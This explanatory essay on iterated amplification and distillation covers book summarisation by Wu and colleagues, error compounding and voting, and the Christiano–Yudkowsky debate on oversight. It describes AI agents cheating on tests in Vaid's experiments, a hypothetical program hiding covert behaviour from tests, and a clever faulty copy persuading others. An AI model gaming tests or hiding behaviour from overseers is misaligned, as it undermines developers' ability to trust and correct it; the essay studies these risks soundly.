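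Once trained, X answers each question in one go instead of dividing it, and may use shortcuts that H never thought of. This is useful because considering a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it, but nobody can trace X's mistakes down a tree the way a reader can trace Laura.

### From toy tasks to books

Wu and colleagues used people instead of a program, and whole novels instead of toy tasks. Software cut each book into pieces by a fixed rule, so neither the people nor the model had to learn to divide it. People wrote summaries of short passages, and a GPT-3 model learned to imitate those summaries. People then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned to produce the kind people preferred. It learned to summarise groups of its own summaries in the same way.

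People judged a summary near the top of the tree by reading the summaries below it, not the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each training example would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. This may be partly because the training rewarded each summary separately, so a summary of chapter two got no extra reward for keeping a small detail that turned out to matter in chapter thirty.

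Each round of training also changed the model's summaries of short passages, which were its input at the next level up. The higher levels therefore always involved text slightly unlike anything it had trained on. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by training on the lowest level first, and found that extra training there generally improved the higher-level summaries.

This was only part of the loop, because the model still needed the tree whenever it summarised a book. It could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it couldn't have learned to summarise a whole book in one go.

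*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) is much closer to the original idea. It splits problems only to produce training answers, and the trained model then solves whole problems in one pass. Its tasks include additions split into blocks of digits, Python problems split into single functions, and questions that need facts from several documents. Another task is to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The initial model was almost always right on the short strings it had trained on, but right only about 60 percent of the time on strings of 11 to 83 symbols. Cutting a long string into short blocks makes each piece easy, but a run can cross the boundary between two blocks, so combining the answers also requires knowing how each block begins and ends.

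These divisions come from fixed rules or from subquestions already written by somebody. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write the subquestions itself, without any solutions, and gives them to a second model as hints while that model learns to reason. Nobody has to combine separate answers. None of these tasks resembles the transit decision, where people would disagree about what a right answer is.

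### What the asker adds when the helper is better

Christiano and colleagues argue that the asker still supplies the goal even when the helper is better at nearly every subquestion, because nobody outside the process scores the answers. In the transit example, the person decides how to weigh costs against benefits and which risks are acceptable.

A round of training improves the helper only if the asker and helper together give better answers than the helper would alone. With a weak asker, they often don't, as the experiments with Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini showed. If the helper is right 90 percent of the time alone and 80 percent of the time when the asker chooses the subquestions, training on their joint answers will teach it to do worse. Before each round, a developer can compare the helper's accuracy with and without the asker on questions with known answers, and the asker can hand over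 the choice of subquestions once they no longer choose well.

But H′ also learns to make the asker's decisions. Once it can reliably predict how the councillor would trade a year of roadworks against a faster journey, the councillor adds something only when a new kind of question comes up or the councillor's views change. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues had to keep retraining H′ because H had to respond to new kinds of answers as X improved.

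The loop may also have a limit. In the exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines a program that chooses better Go moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second program to jump straight to the conclusions the first reaches after 100 steps and continue from there, then train a third on the second in the same way, and so on. If the original would eventually stop improving, so will its successors. AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won, but the amplification loop has no such outside score. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thinks this is sufficient because he expects people to eventually reach good enough answers, even if they can think for only a short time at once.

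### Errors that pass from round to round

If a task needs ten answers and any bad one spoils the result, each round of amplification makes failure about ten times as likely. Christiano's remedy is to follow it with a step that makes the system more reliable. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote on which proposals are acceptable. In the best case, the result is bad only if at least two of the three copies fail. If a copy fails with probability ε, the two steps together give a failure rate of roughly

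3 × (10ε)² = 300ε²

The failure rate after one round is smaller than the starting rate, ε, only if ε is below 1/300. A helper that initially fails 0.1 percent of the time fails about 0.03 percent of the time after one round, and almost never after further rounds. A helper that initially fails 1 percent of the time gets worse, failing about 2.6 percent of the time after one round and 13 percent after two. So the loop can become more reliable as it becomes more capable, but only if it is reliable enough at the start.

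Christiano acknowledges that real voting may fall well short of this. The copies have to agree on a good answer, which is hard if there are 99 different good answers and no way to choose between them. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may also persuade them to accept its proposal.

Voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Suppose the councillor never thinks of the depot and approves budgets that leave it out. The next helper, and every copy that might have voted or objected, then learns that a complete budget doesn't mention a depot. Training can make this worse. If 60 percent of the approved budgets omit the depot, a model that gives its most likely answer may omit it every time. The same effect can reduce random mistakes, since a model that sees the depot in 80 percent of budgets may learn to always include it.

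Christiano proposes to deal with hidden errors by making sure the overseer is always smarter than the model it oversees. H working with many copies of the current helper should be more capable than the next helper, and can inspect how that helper reaches its answers, perhaps because the two share internal parts. If the current helper is trustworthy, the team can make sure the next one is too, and the same argument applies to the following round. But one failure is enough to break the argument, since an overseer made of flawed helpers may not notice the same flaw in their successor.

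Yudkowsky thinks such flaws would be hard to detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Tests can show that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't have such hidden behavior, but he argues that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. The loop would also have to imitate teams of imperfect imitations, and he doesn't know how quickly their good qualities would be lost.

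Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic. He expects plenty of mistakes, and wants to ensure that they make the system less competent but not hostile. He says he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if someone showed that his kind of oversight was impossible. He offered money for good objections, and *Prize for probable problems* records $5,000 for points raised by Wei Dai and others about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

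Early evidence suggests that the effect of seeing an accepted cheat mostly ends with the conversation. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen one went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. But distillation changes the model itself, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in the training data would do lasting damage.

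Hidden tests, which Vaid also recommends, would keep many cheats out of the training data, but they wouldn't catch the missing depot if nobody had written a test for it. A developer training a helper on city budgets could include old projects whose final costs are now known. Those costs would include the depot even if nobody had asked about it.
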